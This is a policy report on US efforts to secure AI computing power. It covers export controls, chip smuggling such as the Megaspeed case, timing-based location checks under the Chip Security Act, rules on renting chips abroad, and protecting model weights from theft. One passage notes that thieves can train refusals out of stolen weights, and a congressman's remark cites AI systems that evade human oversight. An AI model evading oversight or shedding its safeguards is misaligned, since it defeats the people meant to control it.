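Biden and Sullivan had their own reasons for the controls. Sullivan said in September 2022 that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as semiconductors, and he spoke of military and intelligence advantages. Biden told his staff to keep the chip controls narrow, but he also told them to "go for the jugular" in technological competition with China generally. Republicans in Congress wanted stricter controls. In 2023 the House Foreign Affairs Committee, under Michael McCaul, accused the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) of too often putting companies' interests before national security.

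When officials revised the rules that year, the Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip roughly equal to the A800, the modified chip it had made for Chinese customers. Three other departments and the White House rejected the proposal. Support for strict controls therefore extended well beyond the former CSET staff.

CSET's researchers probably had more effect on the timing and design of the controls than on whether the government wanted them. Officials who already hoped to slow China needed to know which machines it could not replace and which countries made them, and CSET had spent two years finding out. Without that work, the government might have acted later or chosen easier targets that did less damage. But no one can test this, and the officials who described the decision to journalists had a stake in how their own roles looked.

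Politico's article, which often appears in the same argument, was about a network of researchers and congressional staff funded by Open Philanthropy, not about chip exports. The network's critics worried about licenses for AI developers, which they thought would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican critic of AI regulation, likewise asked RAND, a large research organization that Matheny now heads, about its part in Biden's executive order on AI. His letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, contains no questions about chips.

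The network did reach export policy later. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI. That October, Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. He did not say which provisions, and "informed" can mean anything from supplying a draft to answering a question. Open Philanthropy later gave him another $2.5 million to spend at his discretion, and he put it toward policy training and research on emerging technology.

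The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays for technology specialists to work in government, began with nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. Biden had already approved the first controls by then, so its fellows probably had little to do with them. Later, one fellow supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another studied them at BIS. The Washington Examiner asked Senator Jim Banks, who introduced the GAIN AI Act, whether the Horizon fellow in his office had worked on it, and got no answer. Horizon said that it takes no policy positions and that the offices decide what fellows do. Someone close to the institute said some fellows were skeptical of export controls.

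The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, is harder to connect to the first rules. It received several Open Philanthropy grants to study the dangers of advanced AI, including one in 2020 for the researcher Paul Scharre. Scharre later argued for licensing the most powerful systems. The center says it takes no institutional positions on policy.

Some also suspect that the money served a commercial purpose. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan entered government, and Anthropic later lobbied for the controls. Moskovitz said any returns would go to philanthropy, and in 2025 he moved his stake, then worth about $500 million, to his charity. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The newspaper acknowledged that donors often support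 people who already agree with them. The timing creates an appearance of conflict, but CSET's advice on equipment dates from 2019, before Anthropic existed.

Some effective altruists outside government who wrote about the October rules that month were surprised by how far the rules went and unsure whether they made a catastrophe less likely. They expected the rules to slow Chinese AI, perhaps by a few years. But they feared that Beijing would conclude it was in a race, that war over Taiwan would become more likely, and that a China with its own chips would have less reason to accept American demands on safety.

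Safety advocates disagreed partly about who would handle powerful AI more carefully. Some favored American developers because OpenAI and DeepMind at least discussed the risk of extinction, and these advocates knew of no comparable Chinese group. Others replied that the Chinese government might be better able than Washington to make its companies obey safety rules. This disagreement makes it unlikely that the whole movement ran a coordinated campaign, although most of the people writing about the rules had not drafted them.

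### From research to lobbying

By late 2024 officials were most worried about chips reaching China through other countries. They had extended license requirements to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023 partly for that reason (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In December 2024 Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024) reported that the administration might limit sales of AI chips worldwide. The result was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025.

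That April, Buchanan defended the rule by saying that if compute was so important to AI, and the United States and its allies had such an advantage in it, "we should be careful where we send this" (Combs, 2025, *'Nvidia has done just fine'*). Sastry and colleagues had similarly argued for treating compute as something governments can count and withhold. Khan's proposal to record sales of AI chips also looks like a modest precursor to the rule, though he had meant it only for countries of concern.

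The rule's controls on model weights went against CSET's early advice. In 2019, Matheny had included "parameter weights" among the parts of AI that officials could not practically list, let alone control. By the time of the rule, a few American companies had begun keeping very valuable weights secret, which gave officials a much clearer target than the openly shared software of 2019.

The CSET papers had compared options and warned about costs to American companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) appealed for a strong rule without such caveats. MacKenzie reports that Carson, ARI's president, predicted that "Big Tech is going to whine and moan about the new framework" and called the matter a national security imperative. He spoke of the Chinese Communist Party and its military allies, but did not mention losing control of AI or giving developers more time for safety.

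ARI also pointed to support from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, one of the most hawkish bodies in Congress. That month the committee had asked BIS to set firm limits on chips and model weights for any country that hosted a Chinese military base. The final rule covered both chips and weights, as ARI had asked. Officials had already been working on a similar rule, so ARI's appeal probably changed little of the text.

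## How would a chip's location be checked, and what would the Chip Security Act require?

Export controls determine who may buy a chip but give officials little way to follow it after the sale. Smugglers exploit this by buying advanced chips lawfully in another country and sending them on to China. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would direct the Commerce Department to require checks on where exported chips are. Its supporters most often recommend timing how long a chip takes to respond to a message. The response cannot travel faster than light, so a quick one means the chip must be near the sender.

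### How many chips reach China illegally

The best-known estimate of chip smuggling, about 140,000 chips in 2024, comes from a statistical model by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and is very uncertain. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) gives a preliminary CNAS figure of 100,000, with a range from tens of thousands to one million depending on the model's assumptions.

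In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a Georgetown research center, explains why nobody has a better estimate of how many chips are smuggled. Court cases and press investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which provide a minimum, but researchers have to guess how much smuggling has gone undetected. For example, 50,000 chips in known schemes would imply a total of 100,000 if investigators had found half of the smuggled chips, and 500,000 if they had found a tenth.

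Tavenner also cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips for 2024 and 2025 together, which have about as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. Erich Grunewald, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), told The Economist that smuggled chips made up a tenth to a half of China's capacity to train AI models. The trade matters even at the low end of these ranges, because tens of thousands of chips would be enough for one large training cluster.

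Smuggling on this scale is possible partly because factories outside the United States make the AI chips that American companies sell abroad, so US investigators find diversions harder to notice. A chip made in Taiwan may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is a chance to divert it. In a typical case, Grunewald says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a shell company in Malaysia or a similar country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to as many as 10,000.

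In March 2026, US prosecutors brought charges in a case involving about $2.5 billion worth of servers. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* uses the figure as evidence of how much money smugglers have made. That reads too much into the figure, because charges are allegations and some of the servers may not have reached China.

*After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes allegations about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, relying partly on reporting by the New York Times. In October 2023, the Commerce Department extended the chip controls to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later, ownership of Megaspeed passed from a holding company belonging to one of its executives, Alice Huang, to a newly formed company in Singapore. Four days after that, Megaspeed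 became a certified Nvidia cloud provider.

At the time, Megaspeed had no customers and no experience running data centers, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then signed Alibaba as its main customer, raised billions of dollars and spent the money on AI chips. Its suppliers did not apply for licenses because on paper it was a Singaporean company. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. McGuire, who campaigns for tighter controls, suspects that one of them was Aivres, the American affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker. US rules do not stop such an affiliate from buying chips inside the United States.

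Investigators have not yet established how many of Megaspeed's chips went to China and how many stayed in Southeast Asia for Chinese customers to use remotely. A location check could reveal chips that had moved to China, but it would not flag chips in an approved Malaysian data center, no matter who was renting them.

Jensen Huang answered questions about Megaspeed before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. According to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, he told the senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China. On a trip to Taiwan in 2025, he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

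Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, denied having believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips or that Alice Huang was a spy. His testimony ended the argument over whether smuggling happens. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips Megaspeed had received, but he did not give a number, so the testimony did not narrow the estimates of how much smuggling there is.

### Why officials want a new kind of check

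The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) looks for signs of smuggling in trade and licensing records, intelligence reports, tips from companies, and exporters' own disclosures. It also sends officers to visit foreign buyers. These methods have led to prosecutions, but BIS has a small staff and can visit only a fraction of the sites.

US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments they thought likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters investigation described in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Agents have to choose those shipments in advance, and a tracker is useful only until someone finds it or unpacks the box. A check that used the chip itself could continue as long as the chip was running.

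GPS is poorly suited to checking a chip's location because its signals are too weak to get through the walls of most data centers and a smuggler can easily fake them. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends measuring how long messages take to travel instead. This method is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and it is precise enough to show that a chip is outside a prohibited country.

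### How timing limits a chip's distance

Modern AI chips can already prove their identity. Each has a secret key, a long number stored in its circuits, which it can use to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a signature came from that chip. Location verification adds a stopwatch:

1. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
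2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. Because the number was new, a recording of an earlier reply would fail.
4. The landmark calculates the greatest distance the messages could have covered in the time.

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the messages spent at most 5 milliseconds going in each direction, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away:

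*maximum distance* = 200 km × (10 ÷ 2) = 1,000 km

The chip is probably much closer than that. Cables do not run in straight lines, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to sign the number. All of these delay the reply, which makes the calculated limit looser, but the chip is still within it.

A landmark in Singapore could be used to check a chip across the strait in Malaysia this way. The southern tip of Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is almost 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply within 10 milliseconds would easily rule it out. The method is harder to use near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometers from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to exclude every site on the Chinese side.

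Several landmarks can narrow the area. If a chip is within 1,000 kilometers of a landmark in Singapore and within 800 kilometers of one in Bangkok, it must be where the two circles overlap. A very cautious inspector might also allow for signals that travel partly by radio, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond. A chip that replied to the Singapore landmark in 10 milliseconds could then be up to 1,500 kilometers away, which would still rule out Hainan.

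A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot make a message from Beijing reach Singapore faster than light. Delaying the reply only enlarges the area where the chip could be, perhaps to include most of the world, and AI Frontiers points out that such a result would itself look suspicious.

### What a timing check leaves open

A successful check shows that the key answering the landmark is within a certain distance of it. It does not show the chip's address, who is using the chip, or what it is computing. Privacy advocates may welcome this, since the exchange reveals no customer data. But BIS still has to find out by other means whether a company like Megaspeed is renting chips to a Chinese developer.

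A failed check is even less informative. The chip may be in China, or it may be switched off, broken or behind a slow connection. If a system covered one million chips and 1% of them failed the check in a given week for innocent reasons, BIS would have 10,000 alerts to sort through. It could ask owners to explain them, but someone would have to judge the explanations.

The scheme also has security weaknesses. An attacker who extracted a chip's key could use it to answer location checks from somewhere else. James Petrie, a specialist at the Future of Life Institute, another group concerned with large-scale AI risk, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia puts the key on the processor itself, where it is very small and hard to remove. Extracting it would require highly specialized equipment, which a determined government might have. Attackers could also tamper with the chip's software or interfere with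 its communications. Smugglers of a few dozen chips would probably not find such attacks worthwhile, but those supplying a whole data center might.

The cost of checking locations looks modest. IAPS estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Its researchers estimate that updating the chips' firmware, the basic software that controls them, would cost less than $1 million. A demonstration on H100 chips used servers from Google's cloud service, so operators might not need to build their own landmarks. However, these figures come from people who favor location checks, and they leave out the cost of investigators to follow up the results.

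Feldgoise and two CSET colleagues, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compared timing with two other kinds of geolocation, GPS and working out a chip's position from the networks it connects to. They also assessed inventory-tracking software and inspections in person, by mail and by video. They found that only timing and in-person inspections met all four of their requirements by being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

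They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and amounts of smuggling, and timing detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every one. This is good evidence that timing is the cheaper way to search, though Feldgoise said that timing has "serious limitations" and that nobody can know how much smuggling it would deter. Inspections would still be useful for following up, since an officer in the building can see whether the chips are there.

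### What the bill would require

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat and former physicist, led the House version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text 42–0 on March 26, 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). On June 28, Huizenga offered a further revision for inclusion in the annual defense bill (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). Congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach the act to that bill, and they may have changed the wording again.

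Huizenga's text covers AI chips already under export controls, and computers containing them, if their makers design or market them for data centers. It leaves out gaming cards, ordinary central processors, network switches and any chip inside the United States. The aim is to detect chips that end up in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, or in other places the Commerce Department chooses.

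After the bill became law, the department would have 210 days to report to Congress on which checks would work and what they would cost. It would have to propose rules within 270 days and issue final ones within a year. From then on, every covered chip going to a foreign country, including an ally, would need some form of check. The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could choose from the following:

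- Inspectors could visit the approved site periodically or take an inventory.
- An American company, or another that the department trusted, could periodically confirm that all its chips were accounted for and under its secure control.
- A trusted landmark could time the chips' replies.
- The department could accept another method, or a combination, that showed "with significant confidence" that a chip had not gone to a prohibited place.

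The Chip Security Act would not necessarily require the timing system that most of its technical supporters have in mind. An American cloud company could probably comply by making regular statements about its own data centers abroad. The Commerce Department would have to require only the checks that its own recommendations supported, so if it disliked the policy, it could recommend weak checks.

The department could also keep a register of where exported chips were and who was using them, and it could demand that information from anyone who had made, sold or guarded them. It could waive the requirements if they put too great a burden on American competitiveness, harmed national security, and left American companies facing large volumes of foreign chips that lacked such checks. It would have to show Congress the figures 30 days before granting a waiver. A company that broke the rules would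 violate the Export Control Reform Act and face that law's existing penalties.

The requirements would begin when a company exported a chip, re-exported it or transferred it within a foreign country. They would do little about the hundreds of thousands of chips that may already be in China.

The bill has become weaker since Cotton introduced it. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the original with the committee's version. Huizenga's June text loosened the bill again.

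| Provision | Original, May 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 | Huizenga's text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First checks on exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year |
| Reports to BIS when a check fails or someone tampers with a chip | Mandatory, within 180 days | Mandatory, within one year | The department may require them |
| First study of stronger checks | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
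| Stronger checks that the study supports | The department must require them | The department may require them | The department may require them |

The change to reporting is the most serious. A company that knows some of its chips have stopped responding is in the best position to warn BIS. Under Huizenga's text, the department could require companies to run checks without requiring them to report failures.

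Another much-disputed provision concerns a "kill switch", which would let someone disable a chip remotely, and "geofencing", which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. Huizenga's text says that nothing in it directs the department to require either one, or to require physical changes to chips for location verification. The provision does not forbid manufacturers to include kill switches, and a separate clause preserves the department's powers under other laws, so it is narrower than the ban on kill switches that supporters often describe.

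### Who is campaigning for it

Safety advocates have supplied much of the technical argument for the bill. IAPS published designs for the timing system and estimates of its cost. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a later IAPS paper by Avellar, lists checks for policymakers that could be in place within about a year, which is the bill's deadline. Petrie has argued that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary keys are already in its chips.

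The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) Action Fund has concentrated on persuading Congress. It has endorsed the bill and published an explainer and a reply to critics, *The Chip Security Act*. Its main argument is that location checks would let American companies safely sell more chips abroad. Without them, it says, BIS has to choose between broad restrictions, which push foreign buyers toward Chinese chips, and generous exports, which help smugglers.

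Groups on the right have made a similar case. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, supports the bill. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies, endorsed it the day before the committee vote. The Heritage Foundation likes the choice of methods because it leaves companies some freedom in how to comply.

Some supporters would also profit from the bill. ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) urges Congress to make location verification a central part of export controls, and GeoComply sells location-checking technology. In June 2026 a group of tracking companies sent a letter in favor of the bill. Their experience is relevant, but they have a clear interest in saying that the checks are practical.

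A few safety advocates think the bill is too weak. Rehman, who has no legal training, noticed that it calls for "periodic" inspections rather than random ones. An owner who knew the date could bring in chips for the day or hide evidence, which is why nuclear inspectors also make visits at short notice. Rehman also objects to the deadlines, because she thinks the most dangerous AI systems might arrive before the stronger checks. The Commerce Department could fix both problems in its regulations, since the bill allows it to act before the deadlines and does not prevent surprise inspections.

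### What opponents say

Nvidia has publicly objected to anything that resembles remote control of its chips. After Chinese authorities questioned the security of its products in 2025, it published a statement with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and one built for the US government might also let in criminals or foreign spies. Some critics compare location checks to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government proposal that would have given officials access to encrypted communications.

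The Action Fund replies that it does not want backdoors either and that the bill "explicitly forbids these mechanisms." That overstates the protection. Under Huizenga's text, the department is not to regard the bill as an instruction to weaken a chip's cybersecurity in any meaningful way. The technical part of the reply is much better. A chip can sign a random number without giving the landmark access to its memory or the power to turn it off, and many phones already report their location to their owners. A badly written firmware update could still create a security hole.

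The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, has focused on cost and practicality. In July 2025 it and other industry groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider "burdensome" tracking requirements and to have experts review their feasibility first. In March 2026 it called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Some critics argued that chips take two to three years to redesign, much longer than the 180 days in the original bill.

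Nvidia's engineers seem to have been less doubtful in private. Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, they reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes the interview. Foster is a sponsor of the bill and said Nvidia had put nothing in writing. The company did not respond to the magazine. His account fits Nvidia's public statement that its chips can already transmit some information about their location. IAPS thinks a firmware update could be ready in as little as six months.

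The industry also got much of what it asked for. Huizenga's text gives companies a year instead of 180 days, requires the department to consult them and study the costs, and does not require changes to hardware. The bill starts with a review, so the objection that the technology needs one before anyone requires it is much weaker.

The industry's argument about trust is harder to answer. Foreign governments and companies may not want chips that report to a server under American influence, even if the chips report very little. If enough of them bought from Huawei instead, the United States would lose both the sales and the ability to control the chips those buyers use. Supporters point out that Huawei's chips are less capable and in shorter supply, and that countries may accept checks in return for easier access to American chips. The original bill listed this exchange as one of its purposes.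 Huizenga's text keeps the idea but asks only for recommendations on loosening export controls, so a country that agreed to the checks would not be guaranteed more chips.

Researchers outside the industry have raised other doubts. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible on a large scale and that a chip's location means little without context. A chip in Singapore may be serving an American company's local customers or be part of a cluster that an intermediary runs for China. The first objection looks weaker now, since checks need not be continuous to catch a chip that has moved to another country. The second is correct, as the Megaspeed allegations illustrate. Location checks would need to work alongside the November 2026 rule on renting chips, which depends on knowing who the customers are.

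CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* examines whether technical controls can replace government enforcement. They cannot do so alone. A landmark server can report that a chip in Malaysia has stopped responding, but someone still has to visit the warehouse, trace the buyer and bring a case. Without more staff, BIS might leave much of the new information unused.

### Nvidia's own tracking software

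Nvidia was developing a product to track chips' locations while its trade association was questioning whether tracking could work. The company introduced the product, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025 as a tool for customers to monitor their chips. It uses server data and communication delays to check whether chips are at authorized locations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). This is close to the method IAPS proposed.

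On November 30, 2026, three days before Huang's Senate testimony, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States to use the software, which is free. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, as Megaspeed did. Earlier that month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in the region would have to join a monitoring program to become official Nvidia partners. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, expects the announcement to particularly affect Nvidia's business partners in Malaysia and Singapore.

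Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips in data centers, which shows that the idea works outside a laboratory. But CNAS thinks smugglers took more chips than that to China in 2024 alone. Nvidia's announcement did not extend the requirement to foreign companies that buy chips for their own use, or to the distributors and resellers through whom many chips are diverted. After Nvidia reportedly stopped selling to Megaspeed, the company obtained chips from other suppliers, which a condition on Nvidia's direct customers alone would not have prevented.

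Nvidia's tool and the IAPS design also differ in who holds the evidence. Nvidia says its tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. A smuggler's front company would be one of those customers, so the result would depend on how well the software resisted tampering and whether Nvidia or BIS checked its reports independently. In the IAPS design, a trusted landmark times the chip's response, and the customer cannot shorten that time.

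Nvidia can also change its policy at any time, whereas companies would face penalties for breaking a rule under the Chip Security Act. Huang told the Senate that no company could stop smuggling on its own and that industry and government would have to work together. By ordering its foreign customers to install a tool, Nvidia has already largely removed one of the main arguments against a legal requirement, that it would be infeasible.

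## What else do campaigners propose to secure computing power?

Companies that US law bars from buying certain chips can still rent them over the internet to train models, and location checks would not detect this. Safety advocates and China hawks have therefore asked for controls on rented computing power. Safety advocates also want developers to protect finished models from theft, and some want chips that can prove what work they have done. Such chips would make export controls easier to enforce, but many supporters are more interested in using them to check that countries comply with an international limit on AI training.

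### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer can use restricted chips without importing them by signing a contract with a data center abroad, for example in Malaysia. It sends its program and training data there, monitors the training run from its own offices, and downloads the finished model's weights. Its staff can also carry the data there by hand. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips.

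Before November 2026, a Chinese developer needed a license to equip its own data center in Malaysia but could rent someone else's without one. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes suspicions that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies this kind of access.

The November 2026 rule limits such rentals to the equivalent of about 760 H200s per data center, unless the chips' exporter gets a license. Morrison Foerster notes that the limit also applies to several data centers linked to work as one, and to a data center that takes on Chinese customers after its chips arrive. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that BIS could also punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions.

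The rule still seems to let a Chinese developer rent several hundred chips from each of several unconnected operators. Chips split up this way would be poorly suited to training one large model, which requires them to exchange data constantly, but they would work well for running a finished model for many users.

### What the Remote Access Security Act would add

The Remote Access Security Act would add "remote access" to the activities BIS can regulate, which already include exports. The bill's text, in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. BIS could then require a license for the access itself and penalize companies that provided it without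 one. The Commerce Department would have to notify two congressional committees of planned regulations but would not need their approval.

The bill would not restrict anyone until BIS wrote such regulations. Its supporters in the House mostly spoke about the Chinese military and surveillance. But Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, also named AI "systems that evade human oversight" as a danger, which is close to what safety advocates fear most.

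The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, and it then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* (2026). In February, the leaders of Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI asked the Senate for the same authority, and FDD Action endorsed the bill in June. The bill is not one of the three that congressional leaders agreed to attach to the defense bill in December, but one of those three, the AI OVERWATCH Act, contains its own language on remote access, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

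The November rule has made the bill less urgent, but the rule applies only when someone exports or transfers a chip. The bill would also clearly cover a Chinese company that logs in to a data center inside the United States. It would also give BIS a stronger legal basis. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rental arrangements "contestable". The bill would not make controls permanent, though, because a later administration could choose not to use the authority.

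The best argument against strict limits on renting is that renting gives the United States more control than selling does. A cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, but nobody can easily take back a chip already in China. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, two compute policy researchers, argued in 2023 that regulating access through the cloud could be more precise than banning sales. If the limits are too strict, Chinese developers may buy smuggled chips or Huawei's instead, and American officials will see less of what they do. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that, before the November rule appeared, Chinese companies were trying to rent more Nvidia capacity abroad because they expected new restrictions.

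### Checking cloud customers

Egan and Heim proposed that cloud companies adopt "know your customer" checks, which banks use against money laundering. A provider would confirm a large customer's identity, find out who ultimately owns it, and ask what it planned to do with the chips. The provider would then watch for changes, such as a small design firm suddenly wanting 5,000 chips. A provider can measure how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much data passes between the chips. From these figures, it can often tell whether the customer is training a large model without reading the customer's data.

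In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a similar rule that would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office without finishing it. Under the Diffusion Rule a year later, a cloud provider that trained a model for a foreign customer was instead supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export it, and to apply for a license if necessary, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

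A newer bill would require much less of the industry. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, a Republican, introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026. According to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), it would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. A provider that earns most of its money from one suspicious customer would have little reason to report that customer.

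Customer checks also have a weakness that chip smugglers exploit. A Chinese developer can rent through a newly formed company in Singapore, and the cloud provider may find nothing wrong with the company's papers. The November rule gives providers a stronger reason to look further, because they could lose their supply of chips.

### Why theft worries safety advocates

Someone who steals the weights of a leading model gets the result of a training run that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Safety advocates worry about this partly because the developer cannot recall a stolen copy. A developer can refuse to help a customer make a biological weapon and can close that customer's account, but someone who has the weights can train the refusals out of the model, often cheaply, and pass copies to others.

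Theft would also undo the lead that export controls are supposed to protect. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, with enmity at 0.8, a theft that cut the gap from 0.4 to 0.1 would raise the chance of disaster from 50% to 87.5%. In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, China steals an American company's best model, and both governments then become less willing to slow down.

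Good security at an American company does nothing about dangerous models that the company releases itself, and does not stop China from developing its own.

### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, provides the usual scale for describing how well a developer protects its weights. It identifies 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing employees, breaking into buildings and exploiting unknown software flaws. It also defines five security levels, each based on the strongest attack it would probably stop.

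| Level | Kind of attack | Attacker's approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | A few days and up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attack by a professional hacker | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operation by a leading state agency | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
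| SL5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues recommended keeping few copies of the weights, giving few employees access to them, and hiring attackers to test the defenses. They thought no company could reach SL5 at the time, and that doing so would take years of research and help from intelligence agencies.

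One relatively cheap defense is to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold a model's weights, because the weights are so large. A model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes. At a limit of one megabyte per second, a thief would need at least 23 days to copy it, even using the whole connection. Ordinary replies to users are much smaller, since a megabyte holds more than 100,000 words of text.

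### What developers and governments have adopted

Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It described more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that a second person approve some kinds of access to the weights. It aimed to stop criminal groups and most other attackers outside government, but did not claim to protect against the most capable states or sophisticated insiders.

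Google DeepMind's safety framework, revised in 2025, uses RAND's scale. It recommends roughly SL2 for models that could substantially help someone make weapons of mass destruction, and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. Google DeepMind added that one company's security would do much less good unless its competitors matched it.

Governments have mostly asked for disclosure or voluntary commitments. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights. Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to protect against insiders and non-state attackers.

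US export policy has moved the other way. The administration never enforced the Diffusion Rule's control on weights, and the November 2026 rule removed the special export classification for them, according to Morrison Foerster. The Diffusion Rule had also set security requirements for approved data center operators, some of which were due to start in January 2026. These would have made stealing weights harder, although export licenses alone would not have stopped a thief. Stealing weights is still a crime, but the new rule has no similar security requirements for them.

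The main objection to these measures is that they slow research, because researchers need permission to access a model or have to use computers with no internet connection. A company that adopts them alone may fall behind its rivals. Very strict secrecy can also hide dangerous behavior from outside experts and make it harder for employees to raise an alarm.

Better security would not stop every way of copying a model, either. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude as training material. This method requires only access to a service that Anthropic sells, not the model's weights. A competitor can pick up many of a model's abilities this way, though it still has to supply its own base model and chips.

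### Chips that can prove how they are used

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature of a chip, or of the equipment around it, that proves something about the chip's use or limits that use. A simple example is timing a chip's replies to check its location. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed a wider set of mechanisms in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 paper for the Center for a New American Security.

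Several of these ideas build on attestation, which recent Nvidia chips already support. When one of these chips starts, it calculates a short fingerprint of the basic software it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with its secret key. Someone elsewhere then compares it with the fingerprint of approved software. If even one character of the software has changed, the two will not match. An extension of this method could show which training program a chip had run without revealing the data.

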